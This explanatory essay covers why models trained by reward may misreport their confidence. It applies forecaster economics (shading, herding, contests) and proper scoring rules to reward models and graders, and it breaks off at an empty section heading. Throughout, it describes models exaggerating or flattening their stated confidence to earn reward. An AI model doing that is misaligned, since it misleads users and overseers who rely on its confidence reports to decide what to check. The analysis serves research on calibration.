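# Incentives to Misreport Confidence in Models Trained by Reward

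## What a confidence report is and how training shapes it

A confidence report is a language model's stated probability that its answer is correct, or a verbal equivalent such as "fairly sure". People use these reports to decide which answers to check, and software uses them to decide when a model should search for more evidence or pass a question to a person. Developers commonly fine-tune models on graded responses, and the grading may reward stating a number other than the model's actual chance of being right. Economists know of a similar problem among professional forecasters, whose published forecasts depend partly on how clients and employers will judge them.

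Suppose a model is asked which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*, an example of an obscure fact from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026). The model names a station and adds that it is 70% confident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards* that once the model has answered, the objective probability that the answer is correct is 0 or 1, and any remaining uncertainty is due to the predictor's limited information and computing power. The 70% is therefore truthful if the model's own information supports that station with probability 0.7.

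A model is calibrated if seven in ten of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise for every other number it states. Calibration therefore can't be judged from a single answer. A stated 70% may be neither calibrated nor an accurate reflection of the model's information. If the grader in training happened to give its best marks to answers that came with "70%", the model would learn to write "70%" whatever its information supported.

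### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets seven right and states 70% confidence in each answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a reader find the three wrong answers. Another model gives the same ten answers but states 100% confidence in five of them, all correct, and 40% in the other five, of which two are correct. It is also calibrated, and a reader knows to look for the errors among the answers given 40%.

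The model that reports 70% every time lacks discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The flat reports score 0.5, the value expected from random confidence reports, while the varied reports score about 0.86.

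When discrimination is weak, withholding a model's least confident answers to reduce errors also removes many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% this way meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. Most published AUROC values for realistic factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85, and even at 0.85 around 28% of correct answers are lost.

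Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration as a single number. Answers are sorted into bands by stated confidence, and ECE is the average gap between the mean confidence and the share correct in each band, weighted by the number of answers in the band. It can be calculated by hand from the results below, which come from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). In that study, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to list open conjectures in geometric analysis, state its probability of resolving each one, and then try. These are forecasts made before an attempt rather than reports on a finished answer, but the arithmetic is the same.

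| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The weighted gap is 0.513. The model's confidence reports implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 problems, but it solved 9. The reports were poor as probabilities but ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 17 problems rated at 75% or more accounted for 4 of the 9 solutions. Selection may have widened the gap, because the model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or better, and selecting high estimates also tends to select overestimates.

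A model with a better ECE can also give less useful confidence reports. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. Model A always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and states 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Model A has an ECE of zero and Model B has an ECE of 0.16, but only Model B's reports help a reader decide which answers to trust.

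Overconfidence varies considerably between current models. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), nearly all of GPT-5.6-sol's answers fell in one confidence band, where it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

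### How reward changes what a model states

In reward-driven fine-tuning, the model writes several responses to a question, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-reward responses more likely and the lower-reward ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. GRPO, the algorithm that *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) takes as its starting point, compares each response's reward with the average for its group. If five of eight sampled answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.625. Each right answer is 0.375 above the average and each wrong one is 0.625 below it. The algorithm scales these differences by the spread of rewards in the group before adjusting the parameters.

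The grade can come indirectly from people. Raters compare responses and mark the one they prefer, developers train a reward model to predict those choices, and the reward model then grades new responses. This procedure does not guarantee that the grade depends on whether an answer is true. For example, a rater who cannot check the name of a television station can only judge how the answer reads.

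In automatic checking, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program replaces the raters. It compares the final answer with an answer key and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reward now depends on whether the answer is correct but not on the stated confidence, so a lucky guess at "99% sure" gets the same reward as a sound answer at "70% sure". Developers also combine the two kinds of grader. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training selects for, the coding agent's reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a reward model's score.

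Both kinds of training have left models less well calibrated, though not in every case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human-feedback training worsened the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities, possibly because reward models tend to favour confident responses. It also cites work in which such training improved calibration. The chat format may explain part of the decline. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that chat-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

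*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that GRPO training with an answer key raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and that overconfidence grew with it. A reward that ignores confidence can evidently still change it. Damani and colleagues trained a model for correctness alone on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but AUROC was 0.50, which means the model's confidence did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The ECE of 0.37 equals the share of wrong answers, which is what a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time.

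### What an incentive means for a trained model

Economists say that a forecaster has an incentive to exaggerate when exaggeration raises the forecaster's expected pay. A language model can have an incentive in a similar sense without having a motive. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, an essay on how reinforcement learning works, explains that the usual algorithms use the reward to update the model's parameters and never give it to the model itself. A grader therefore gives a model an incentive to state 95% if the model's responses containing "95%" score higher on average than its other responses, so that training makes them more frequent. *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the related point that reward shapes a model's habits and need not become its goal.

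That doesn't rule out a model that aims at reward. *The behavioral selection model* counts reward-seeking as one of several motivations that would all score well in training, alongside a set of narrow habits. The difference hardly matters for predicting reports during training, but it matters later. A model with the habit of writing "95%" and a model that works out what its grader rewards can earn identical rewards for months, then behave differently when the grader changes or disappears.

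An incentive also determines only the direction in which training pushes a model's reports. Training can strengthen a report only if the model sometimes produces it, and models state few distinct confidence values. Cacioli cites an experiment in which more than 78% of reports on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers. A model that never writes "55%" will not learn to do so, even if that report would earn a higher reward.

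### Failing to know and failing to report

Rewarding honesty cannot fix a bad confidence report when nothing inside the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The best such a model can do is state its average accuracy every time. Yona and colleagues suspect that models are often in this position with obscure facts. In other cases the model has a usable signal, but its stated confidence doesn't follow it, and a better reward can help. Cacioli makes the same practical distinction, arguing that a model needs better data or design if it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and recalibration if it can but monitors itself badly.

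There is evidence that the signal often exists. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined a model's internal state as it writes its confidence, before and after training for calibration, and concluded that the pretrained model already held the information and that training mainly improved how the model put it into words. After training, the model reported low confidence on most of its remaining errors.

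Yona and colleagues propose a remedy they call faithful uncertainty, in which "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This is a weaker requirement than reporting a truthful probability of being correct, because a model can meet it while repeating the same mistake every time.

### Scores that make the truthful report the best one

A grader can make the reward depend on the model's stated confidence by scoring that number against whether the answer is right. Let p be the probability that the answer is right given the model's information, and c the probability the model reports. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes every such reward by two functions, f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, so the expected reward is p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c).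 The pair is a proper scoring rule if reporting c = p gives the highest expected reward for every p, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. His solution charges the squared distance between report and outcome: (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is

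p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

= (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report affects only the first term, which is zero at c = p and positive everywhere else. With p = 0.7, the expected Brier score is 0.21 for a truthful report, 0.22 for a report of 0.6 and 0.30 for a report of 1. The second term reflects uncertainty about whether the answer is right, so it remains even when the report is truthful. It shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so the Brier score also favours reporters who can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Cacioli's Model B scores better than Model A, at 0.074 against 0.090. The derivation assumes the answer is fixed; a reward that also affects the choice of answer has to meet further conditions.

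Reporting 50% on everything gives a penalty of 0.25, which is a useful baseline. The conjecture forecasts in the table above are worse, at 0.351. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private multiple-choice test, penalties ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two models did better than the human tester, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

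Plausible alternatives to the squared penalty can make extreme reports score better than honest ones. Suppose the reward is +c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one. The expected reward is pc − (1 − p)c = c(2p − 1), which is linear in c, so the best report is 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it. When p = 0.7, a model's expected reward is 0.28 for reporting 0.7 and 0.40 for reporting 1. Penalizing the absolute distance between report and outcome has the same effect, because the expected penalty is also linear in the report. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) uses this penalty as an example of a score that is not proper.

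This mistake still occurs. Tan and colleagues found that a recently proposed reward, which uses the absolute difference between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, is also not proper. How much it distorts reports would depend on the smoothing, because if p itself could be observed, the absolute difference between stated confidence and p would be smallest when the report is truthful.

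Other rules are proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of a score that depends only on whether the report falls on the correct side of one half. Grading by answer key alone is a more extreme case. With f(c) = 1 and g(c) = 0, the expected reward is p for every c, so the truthful report is optimal, but so is every other report, including 100%.

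Language models are trained with a strictly proper score even before fine-tuning. The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually follows. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its loss by shifting probability away from its top answers, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement.

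One study measured confidence by sampling 50 responses to each question and taking the share that gave the most common answer. By this measure, models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered directly, but not when they reasoned at length about mathematics. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the pretrained version and a version fine-tuned to imitate example responses stayed better calibrated, while a version further trained on preference comparisons became markedly miscalibrated. Because the study measured agreement among sampled answers rather than probabilities the model stated, its results are only indirect evidence of the confidence a model would report.

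### Who sets the reward, and whether it moves

Confidence reports can be rewarded in four ways. Under a committed rule, a formula fixed in advance, such as the Brier score, calculates the reward from the report and the outcome. An inferring grader uses the report and the outcome to judge how well informed the reporter is and rewards it accordingly, as in economists' models of reputation. In a contest, the reward depends on how well a report does against the reports of others. Under reward for use, the reporter is rewarded only if somebody acts on the answer or picks the model for the job.

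When the designer commits to a rule, training is a one-sided optimisation, because the function from report and outcome to reward stays fixed. The designer can then find the best report with calculus, as above. Training against a frozen reward model is also one-sided, even though its reward may have little to do with the outcome. Training becomes a game when the grading responds to the reports. This happens when developers retrain the reward model on ratings of the new responses, when the grader is itself a model in training, or when several models compete and all adapt. Even a fixed reward can become part of a larger game, because developers test their models, change the training and decide which ones to deploy, as *The behavioral selection model* notes.

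In a game, the best report depends on what the other parties do, so we look for an equilibrium, a state in which no party gains by changing its behavior alone. A trained model and its grader are in equilibrium when further training against the current grader does not change the model's reports, and refitting the grader to those reports does not change the grades. This does not require the model or the grader to reason about the other.

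Reports in such a state need not be truthful. Suppose raters have learned that a model reports 90% when 70% would be right, and now subtract twenty points. If the reward rises with how reliable the raters think an answer is, a truthful report of 70% earns less than a report of 90%, because the raters take it to mean 50%. If still bolder claims reduce the expected reward, say because raters severely punish errors made at 99%, the reports will settle at 90% even though the raters correct for the exaggeration.

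## When the grader judges how well informed the reporter is

Forecasters earn more when clients and employers think they have good information. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) asked what such forecasters would report to a market that judges them on both the forecast and what later happened. They found that honesty is not the best strategy for these forecasters, even though an honest forecast is the most accurate one they can give. Forecasters who want to seem well informed therefore give less accurate forecasts than they could.

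Economists call this situation reputational cheap talk. Talk is "cheap" when a report affects the speaker only through what the listener concludes from it. Here the listener is a grader that infers how well informed the speaker is.

### Why an honest forecast doesn't pay

Suppose a forecaster predicts next year's economic growth, x. Public information gives x a normal distribution with mean m and precision v (one divided by the variance). The forecaster also has a private signal s, which equals x plus a normal error with precision t. Talented forecasters tend to have smaller errors, but neither the forecaster nor the grader knows how talented this one is, so t describes the signal averaged over the possible talents.

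An honest forecaster combines the two sources of information, weighting each by its precision:

h(s) = (t·s + v·m) / (t + v).

Let t = v = 1, m = 0 and s = 2. The signal and the public information then get equal weight, so the forecaster's belief about growth has a mean of 1, which is the honest forecast, and a variance of 1/(t + v) = 0.5.

If the grader believes that forecasts are honest, the grader can use the formula to recover the signal from the forecast. In this example, the signal is twice the forecast. Once growth is known, the grader compares it with the signal, and the closer the two are, the more talented the forecaster seems. The grader uses the signal rather than the forecast because the forecast is partly based on public information, which anyone could have supplied.

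An honest forecast of 1 tells the grader that the signal was 2. But the forecaster expects growth of about 1, so this signal will probably look too high. A forecast of 0.5 makes the grader think that the signal was 1, exactly where the forecaster expects growth to be. If ŝ is the signal the grader infers, the expected squared distance between it and the outcome is

(ŝ − h(s))² + 1/(t + v).

This comes to 1.5 for the honest forecast and 0.5 for the shaded one. The best choice is always ŝ = h(s), so the forecaster reports what an honest forecaster with signal h(s) would report:

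h(h(s)) = (t/(t + v))²·s + [1 − (t/(t + v))²]·m.

An honest forecaster puts a weight of t/(t + v) on the signal, and a forecaster who shades puts the square of that weight on it. Any penalty that grows with the distance gives the same result as the squared distance, because the forecaster's uncertainty about x is symmetric around h(s).

Shading improves the forecaster's reputation but raises the forecast's expected squared error from 0.5 to 0.75. According to *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013), forecasters shade because they look better informed than they are if they can persuade the market that their prediction rests entirely on private information.

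The incentive depends on the reporter having both a signal and public information. If the signal is nearly perfect, or if there is almost no public information, t/(t + v) is close to 1 and squaring it changes little. For a given signal, shading is greatest when the two sources are equally precise, as in the example.

Even honest forecasts vary less than outcomes, because an honest forecaster discounts a noisy signal. This lower variation is therefore not evidence of shading, although the press often treats it that way. Shaded forecasts differ from honest ones in having a predictable error. If growth averages 1 after a shaded forecast of 0.5, the forecast is too low by 0.5 on average, whereas growth averages 1 after an honest forecast of 1.

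### What gets through when the grader expects shading

A grader who knows about the shading can correct for it by reading a forecast of 0.5 as a signal of 2. The forecaster then does better by forecasting 0.25, which the grader reads as a signal of 1. If the grader learns to correct for that too, the best forecast falls to 0.125, and it halves again with each further correction.

No such correction can lead to an equilibrium. As long as each signal leads to a different forecast, a grader who understands the pattern can recover the signal, and a forecaster with a signal of 2 would rather have the grader believe it was 1. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that in equilibrium several signals must share the same forecast, so the forecaster cannot reveal everything.

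They give an example in which the forecaster says only "high" or "low", depending on whether the signal is above or below m. A forecaster with a signal above m thinks x will probably be above m too, and "high" earns the better reputation when it is, so saying "high" is in the forecaster's interest. The dividing line has to be at m. If it were at 1 in the running example, a forecaster with a signal of 1.2 would expect growth of 0.6, which is below the line, and would say "low" when the rule calls for "high".

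If the forecaster translates each message into the growth rate that it implies, the two possible forecasts are

m ± √(2t / (πv(v + t))),

which is ±0.56 in the example. A forecaster with a signal of 2 and one with a signal of 0.1 both forecast 0.56. The formulas also give the average accuracy of each way of reporting, over all the signals a forecaster might receive:

| How the forecaster reports | Forecast when s = 2 | Mean squared error |
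|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 1 | 0.50 |
| Shaded, taken at face value | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| "High" or "low" only | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Always the public mean | 0 | 1.00 |

A reader who knows about the shading can double the forecast and get back to an error of 0.50. No such correction works for "high" and "low", because the report no longer contains the detail. The two-message forecasts are also unbiased, since growth averages 0.56 when the forecaster says 0.56. A test for bias alone will therefore miss the problem, just as a calibration test passes the model that always states 70%.

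There is always a still less informative equilibrium, in which the forecaster makes the same report whatever the signal and the grader ignores it. There may also be no equilibrium more informative than one with two messages. In the earlier paper *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) used a different signal distribution and proved that every informative equilibrium has exactly two messages.

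Honesty also fails for distributions other than the normal. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, prove that with continuous signals, full honesty fails for almost every combination of public beliefs and preferences over reputation. The exceptions are special cases, such as a complete absence of public information, or a signal that is either exactly right or pure noise. In the latter case, only the truthful report has any chance of matching the outcome exactly.

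### A yes-or-no question

The reporter can still be honest when there are only two signals, as long as the grader doesn't start out too sure of the answer. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and the grader initially thinks A is right with probability 0.8. The reporter is equally likely to be good, with signals that are right 90% of the time, or bad, with signals that are right 50% of the time. Neither the reporter nor the grader knows which, so they both expect the signal to be right 70% of the time.

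The reporter's signal points to B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is right is now

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

The signal has weakened the case for A, but A is still the more likely answer. Suppose the grader takes reports to be honest accounts of the signal. A report that proves right raises the probability that the reporter is good from 0.5 to 0.45/0.7 = 0.64. One that proves wrong lowers it to 0.05/0.3 = 0.17. The reporter's expected reputation is therefore

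- for reporting B: 0.37 × 0.64 + 0.63 × 0.17 = 0.34;
- for reporting A: 0.63 × 0.64 + 0.37 × 0.17 = 0.47.

So the reporter says A. It would also have said A if the signal had pointed to A, and the report therefore reveals nothing about the signal. A listener who hears "A" should stay at 0.8, although the reporter knows whether the right figure is 0.90, after a signal for A, or 0.63, after a signal against it.

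In general, the reporter gains by naming the answer that is more likely to be right. Let q be the grader's prior for A and a the average accuracy of the signals. After a signal for B, A is still more likely if q(1 − a) > (1 − q)a, which simplifies to q > a. In this example a is 0.7, so honesty requires a prior for A of at most 0.7. The same argument for signals that favour A shows that the prior must be at least 0.3. Outside that range, the only equilibrium is the uninformative one.

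Better reporters can be honest over a wider range of priors because a is higher. That range is still limited if signals vary in strength, since even an expert sometimes has only a weak signal. *Professional Advice* finds that with two possible outcomes and continuous signals, no expert, however good, can say anything credible once the prior for either outcome exceeds two thirds.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the yes-or-no case in a laboratory with 94 participants. The reporter saw the colour of a ball's shell but not of its core. The ball came from one of two equally likely urns. In one urn, the shell and core always matched, and in the other, the shell's colour gave no information about the core's. The evaluator then saw the report and the core's colour, and judged the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned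 more when the evaluator judged this probability to be higher.

Here the average accuracy is 0.75, halfway between 1 and 0.5. Honesty can therefore be an equilibrium when the prior for a blue core is 0.6 but not when it is 0.8. Experienced reporters chose to be truthful 49% of the time at 0.6 and 37% at 0.8. The difference is in the predicted direction, but reporters misreported about half the time even at 0.6, where honesty could be an equilibrium, and about 30% of them were mostly truthful under both priors. The experimenters suggest that some people dislike lying.

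At a prior of 0.6, the reporter's best choice depends on how much the evaluator trusts reports, so misreporting is not necessarily a mistake. If the evaluator trusts reports completely, a reporter who has seen an orange shell gets an expected reputation of 0.44 by saying "orange" and 0.22 by saying "blue". If the evaluator expects every reporter to say "blue" regardless of what they saw, "blue" reveals nothing and leaves the reputation at 0.50, so misreporting is better. Honesty becomes the better choice when the evaluator thinks reporters are truthful more than 4/7 of the time. Either behavior can therefore sustain itself if the evaluator expects it.

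### Herding on earlier reports

Public information can include what other people have already said. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, used concern for reputation to explain why managers copy each other's investments and ignore their own information. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb but doesn't know which. Smart managers get informative signals and dumb ones get noise.

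The model also assumes that smart managers' signals are correlated, so two smart managers tend to see the same thing even when it is misleading. Disagreement between two managers therefore suggests that at least one is dumb. If the first manager invests, a second manager with a bad signal can protect their reputation by investing too. If the investment fails, their reputation suffers less than if they had failed alone, because smart managers often make the same mistake.

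In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the second manager imitates the first because agreeing with the first is itself a sign of ability. This differs from shading, in which a forecaster moves toward what the public already believes and needs no predecessor.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in their comment *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers can herd even without correlated signals. Scharfstein and Stein had chosen a prior at which, with independent signals, the second manager is exactly indifferent between honesty and copying, so correlation was needed to tip the balance. At almost any other prior, the first manager's decision can do it alone by changing what everyone believes. The yes-or-no example shows how. If the prior for A is 0.6 and the first reporter honestly says A, the probability of A rises to

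(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.78.

This is above 0.7, so the second reporter says A whatever the signal. The second report therefore adds no information, although the second reporter is just as well informed as the first. With a prior of 0.5, the probability would have risen to exactly 0.7, which is the point of indifference in Scharfstein and Stein's case.

People can also herd without caring about reputation. An investor who wants only to make money may rationally copy earlier investors, because their decisions together contain more information than the investor's own private signal. When two kinds of error are equally likely, this statistical herding can produce the same sequence of decisions as reputational herding, so an observer can't infer the incentive from the copying alone.

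Evidence from financial markets is mixed. Marinovic and colleagues cite studies in which less experienced analysts herd more, as expected if they still have a reputation to earn. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* also predicts that decision makers with a high reputation herd less, because they trust their own signals more and have less to fear from a bad outcome. But the best tests that Ottaviani and Sørensen reviewed in 2006 found that analysts' earnings forecasts were too extreme rather than too cautious. These analysts may still have cared about their reputations, since forecasters also compete with one another, and those who know their own ability have an incentive to exaggerate.

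### Committing to a score in advance

Shading disappears if the grader promises to reward accuracy by a fixed formula and keeps the promise. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, the formula depends on the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The grader no longer tries to recover the signal, so the forecaster has no reason to disguise it. With a signal of 2, the best forecast is 1, because the forecaster expects growth of 1.

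Employers in a market would find the promise hard to keep. Once growth is known, an employer can learn more about a forecaster's talent by inferring the forecaster's signal from the forecast than by looking at the error alone, and has good reason to do so when hiring. A developer who trains a model with a committed rule can keep the promise more easily, because the program calculates the reward the same way each time. The developer can still study the reports to learn how well informed the model is, as long as the conclusions don't affect the reward.

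The fixed formula has to suit the kind of report. Absolute distance works for growth forecasts because the forecaster's uncertainty is symmetric, which means the same forecast minimises both absolute and squared error. A probability scored against a yes-or-no outcome needs a strictly proper rule, such as the Brier score.

The report's format must also let the reporter convey the information. In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari advises evaluators to judge experts by how accurate they prove to be, rather than by the advice itself. Rewarding accuracy is not enough if the expert can say only "A" or "B". The reporter in the yes-or-no example thinks A is right with probability 0.63, and therefore says A under any rule that simply rewards being right. If the reporter can state a probability and faces a Brier penalty, the expected penalty is 0.233 for reporting 0.63 and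 0.261 for repeating the grader's 0.8. Reporting 0.63 also lets the next person work out the reporter's signal, so reporters who answer in turn can add to each other's information and don't need to hide it.

Adding an accuracy score to a reputational reward only partly solves the problem. Suppose the grader trusts the forecaster, and the penalty is the equally weighted sum of the forecast's squared error and the squared distance between the inferred signal and the outcome. With a signal of 2, the forecast that minimizes the expected penalty is 0.6, compared with 0.5 when only reputation counts.

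If the grader also corrects for the shading, the limits are tighter. The forecast can then be a fixed multiple of the signal in equilibrium only if reputation has at most one eighth of the weight of accuracy. At that limit, the signal gets half the weight it would get in an honest forecast. Marinovic and colleagues find a similar threshold when forecasters care about both reputation and winning a contest. If reputation matters too much, the forecasters can no longer reveal their signals fully.

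*Reputational cheap talk* describes another possibility, which is to pay the forecaster an extra amount that depends only on the report and cancels the incentive to shade. In the growth example, where reputation falls with the squared distance, this payment would be half the square of the inferred signal. It makes bold forecasts just attractive enough to restore honesty. But the right amount depends on how good the forecaster's information is. If t were 4 instead of 1, the same payment would lead the better-informed forecaster to exaggerate, imitating someone with a signal 60% larger. A committed accuracy score doesn't have to be adjusted for the quality of the forecaster's information.

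### What this suggests for reward models

Economists developed these results for people, and applying them to fine-tuned language models is an inference. The closest parallel is a reward model, or another language model used as a judge, that receives a response and the correct answer and rates how knowledgeable the response appears. This model may not explicitly represent a private signal. Its ratings can still resemble those of a grader who infers how well informed the reporter is, if certain combinations of report and outcome were associated with good information in its training data.

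A frozen reward model resembles the market that believes forecasts are honest. It learned what reports mean from earlier responses, and its interpretation stays fixed as the model being trained changes. If the earlier reports were honest, shading gets a higher reward throughout training. In the numerical example above, training would push the answer for a signal of 2 from 1 toward 0.5 and could leave it there. The bias might be easy to correct afterwards, because different signals would still lead to different answers.

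Retraining the grader on the new responses removes the mistake that rewarded shading, but it also starts the sequence of corrections described earlier. The grader learns to read 0.5 as a signal of 2, and further training moves the model toward reporting 0.25. After several rounds, very different signals would produce similar reports, and a model that uses few distinct numbers would give the same report for many of them. The reports would then move toward the coarse equilibrium and lose information that no later correction could restore. The theory doesn't determine whether training would stop at "high" and "low" or continue until every report was the same.

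The laboratory experiment offers a rough comparison, because Meloso and colleagues also replaced the human evaluators with computer programs. One program treated every report as truthful, like a frozen grader fitted to honest reports. Another updated its assessment of reporters from their past behavior, as a retrained grader would. With the first program and a prior of 0.6, reporters learned to tell the truth, but with the second they misreported about as much as with human evaluators. A frozen grader can thus sustain honesty when the public prior is weak enough, and retraining it may increase misreporting.

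The yes-or-no case is the closest match for confidence reports. Let A mean "the model's answer is right", and suppose the grader expects the model to be right on 80% of questions on some topic. If the model's information about its own answers is no better than the reporter's in the example, the reward favours sounding confident on all of them, including those where a truthful report would be 63%. On a topic where the grader expects only 20% of answers to be right, the reward favours sounding doubtful throughout. The stated confidence would then reflect the grader's expectation for the topic and give little information about the particular answer.

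The parallel fails when the grader never learns whether an answer is right, as often happens when reward models learn from people's preferences. Every result above relies on the grader comparing the report with the outcome. *Professional Advice* shows that without this comparison, no informative equilibrium exists in its model unless the prior is exactly balanced. If one report produced a better reputation than another, reporters would choose it whatever their signals, so it would reveal nothing about those signals.

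A frozen reward model that never sees outcomes can still score some reports higher than others, because its scores don't adjust when the reports stop being informative. The highest-scoring reports depend on what people preferred in the training data, which may be confident wording or agreement with the user's views, so they need not be close to the prior.

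## When reports compete or serve to display ability

Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a probability of 0.7, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report 0.7, they tie and each wins half the time. But if one reports 0.71, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The other can then do better by reporting 0.72, and they have reason to keep outdoing each other until both report 1. Neither then gains by reporting less than 1, because a forecaster who did so would win only if the event didn't happen, which is 30% of the time.

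Each forecaster still wins half the time, so neither gains from exaggerating. Their readers lose information, because two forecasters who believed 0.55 would also have reported 1. The incentive to exaggerate comes from the prize rather than the Brier score, since a forecaster paid according to the score would report 0.7. When the better score wins a prize, the size of the lead doesn't matter, so forecasters benefit from accepting a worse average score in return for winning more often.

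*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) finds that forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1. The rivals need not hold the same beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who assign an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, to which she assigns probability 0.2. If she instead reports anything above 0.9 while the other stays honest, she expects to win with probability 0.8.

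A contest can even guarantee that the best forecaster loses. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5 and three people report 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The person who reports 0.5 is exactly right but always loses, to the one who reports 0.9 if the event happens and to the one who reports 0.1 if it doesn't.

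Andrew Landgraf acted on this incentive when he won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. In an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, he said he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

### Contests with many entrants

Ottaviani and Sørensen also analysed a contest among forecasters who predict a number, such as next year's growth, and have different private signals. The closest forecast wins. With a very large number of entrants, some forecasts will be almost exactly right, so a forecaster can win only by being right too, and must share the prize with everyone else who is. The expected payoff from a forecast is therefore proportional to

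(chance that the forecast is right) / (number of other forecasters who are right if it is).

In the running example, the public expects growth of m = 0, the public information and the private signals are equally precise (v = t = 1), and one forecaster has a signal of 2. Her honest forecast is 1. Suppose all her rivals are honest. If she moves from 1 to 1.1, her chance of being right falls by only 1%, because her belief is a bell curve, which is flat at the top. The number of rivals who would share the prize falls by 10%, because their forecasts cluster around the public mean and fewer of them are right when growth lands further from it. Together, these changes raise her expected payoff by about 10%.

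Against honest rivals, her best forecast is 2, which is her raw signal with no allowance for public information. But if all her rivals reported their raw signals, equally many would be right wherever growth landed, and her best forecast would again be the honest one. The equilibrium lies between these extremes. If everyone puts weight C on the signal and the rest on the public mean, nobody gains by changing alone when vC² + tC − t = 0, which gives

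C = (√(t² + 4vt) − t) / (2v).

When t = v = 1, the weight is 0.618, compared with an honest weight of 0.5, so the forecaster with a signal of 2 forecasts 1.24. Mean squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

A reader who knows about the contest can multiply the growth forecast by 0.81 to recover the honest one. The reader can't correct the reports in the contest between the two forecasters who report 1, because a probability can't exceed 1 and different beliefs lead to the same report. Confidence reports have the same limits, so competition can destroy more information in them than in growth forecasts.

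As with shading, the distortion depends on forecasters having both public and private information. Without public information, forecasters have no crowd around the mean to avoid, and honesty is an equilibrium. Without private information, they spread out until their forecasts have the same distribution as the public belief about growth, and this spread looks like a wide range of informed opinion.

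### Balancing reputation against competition

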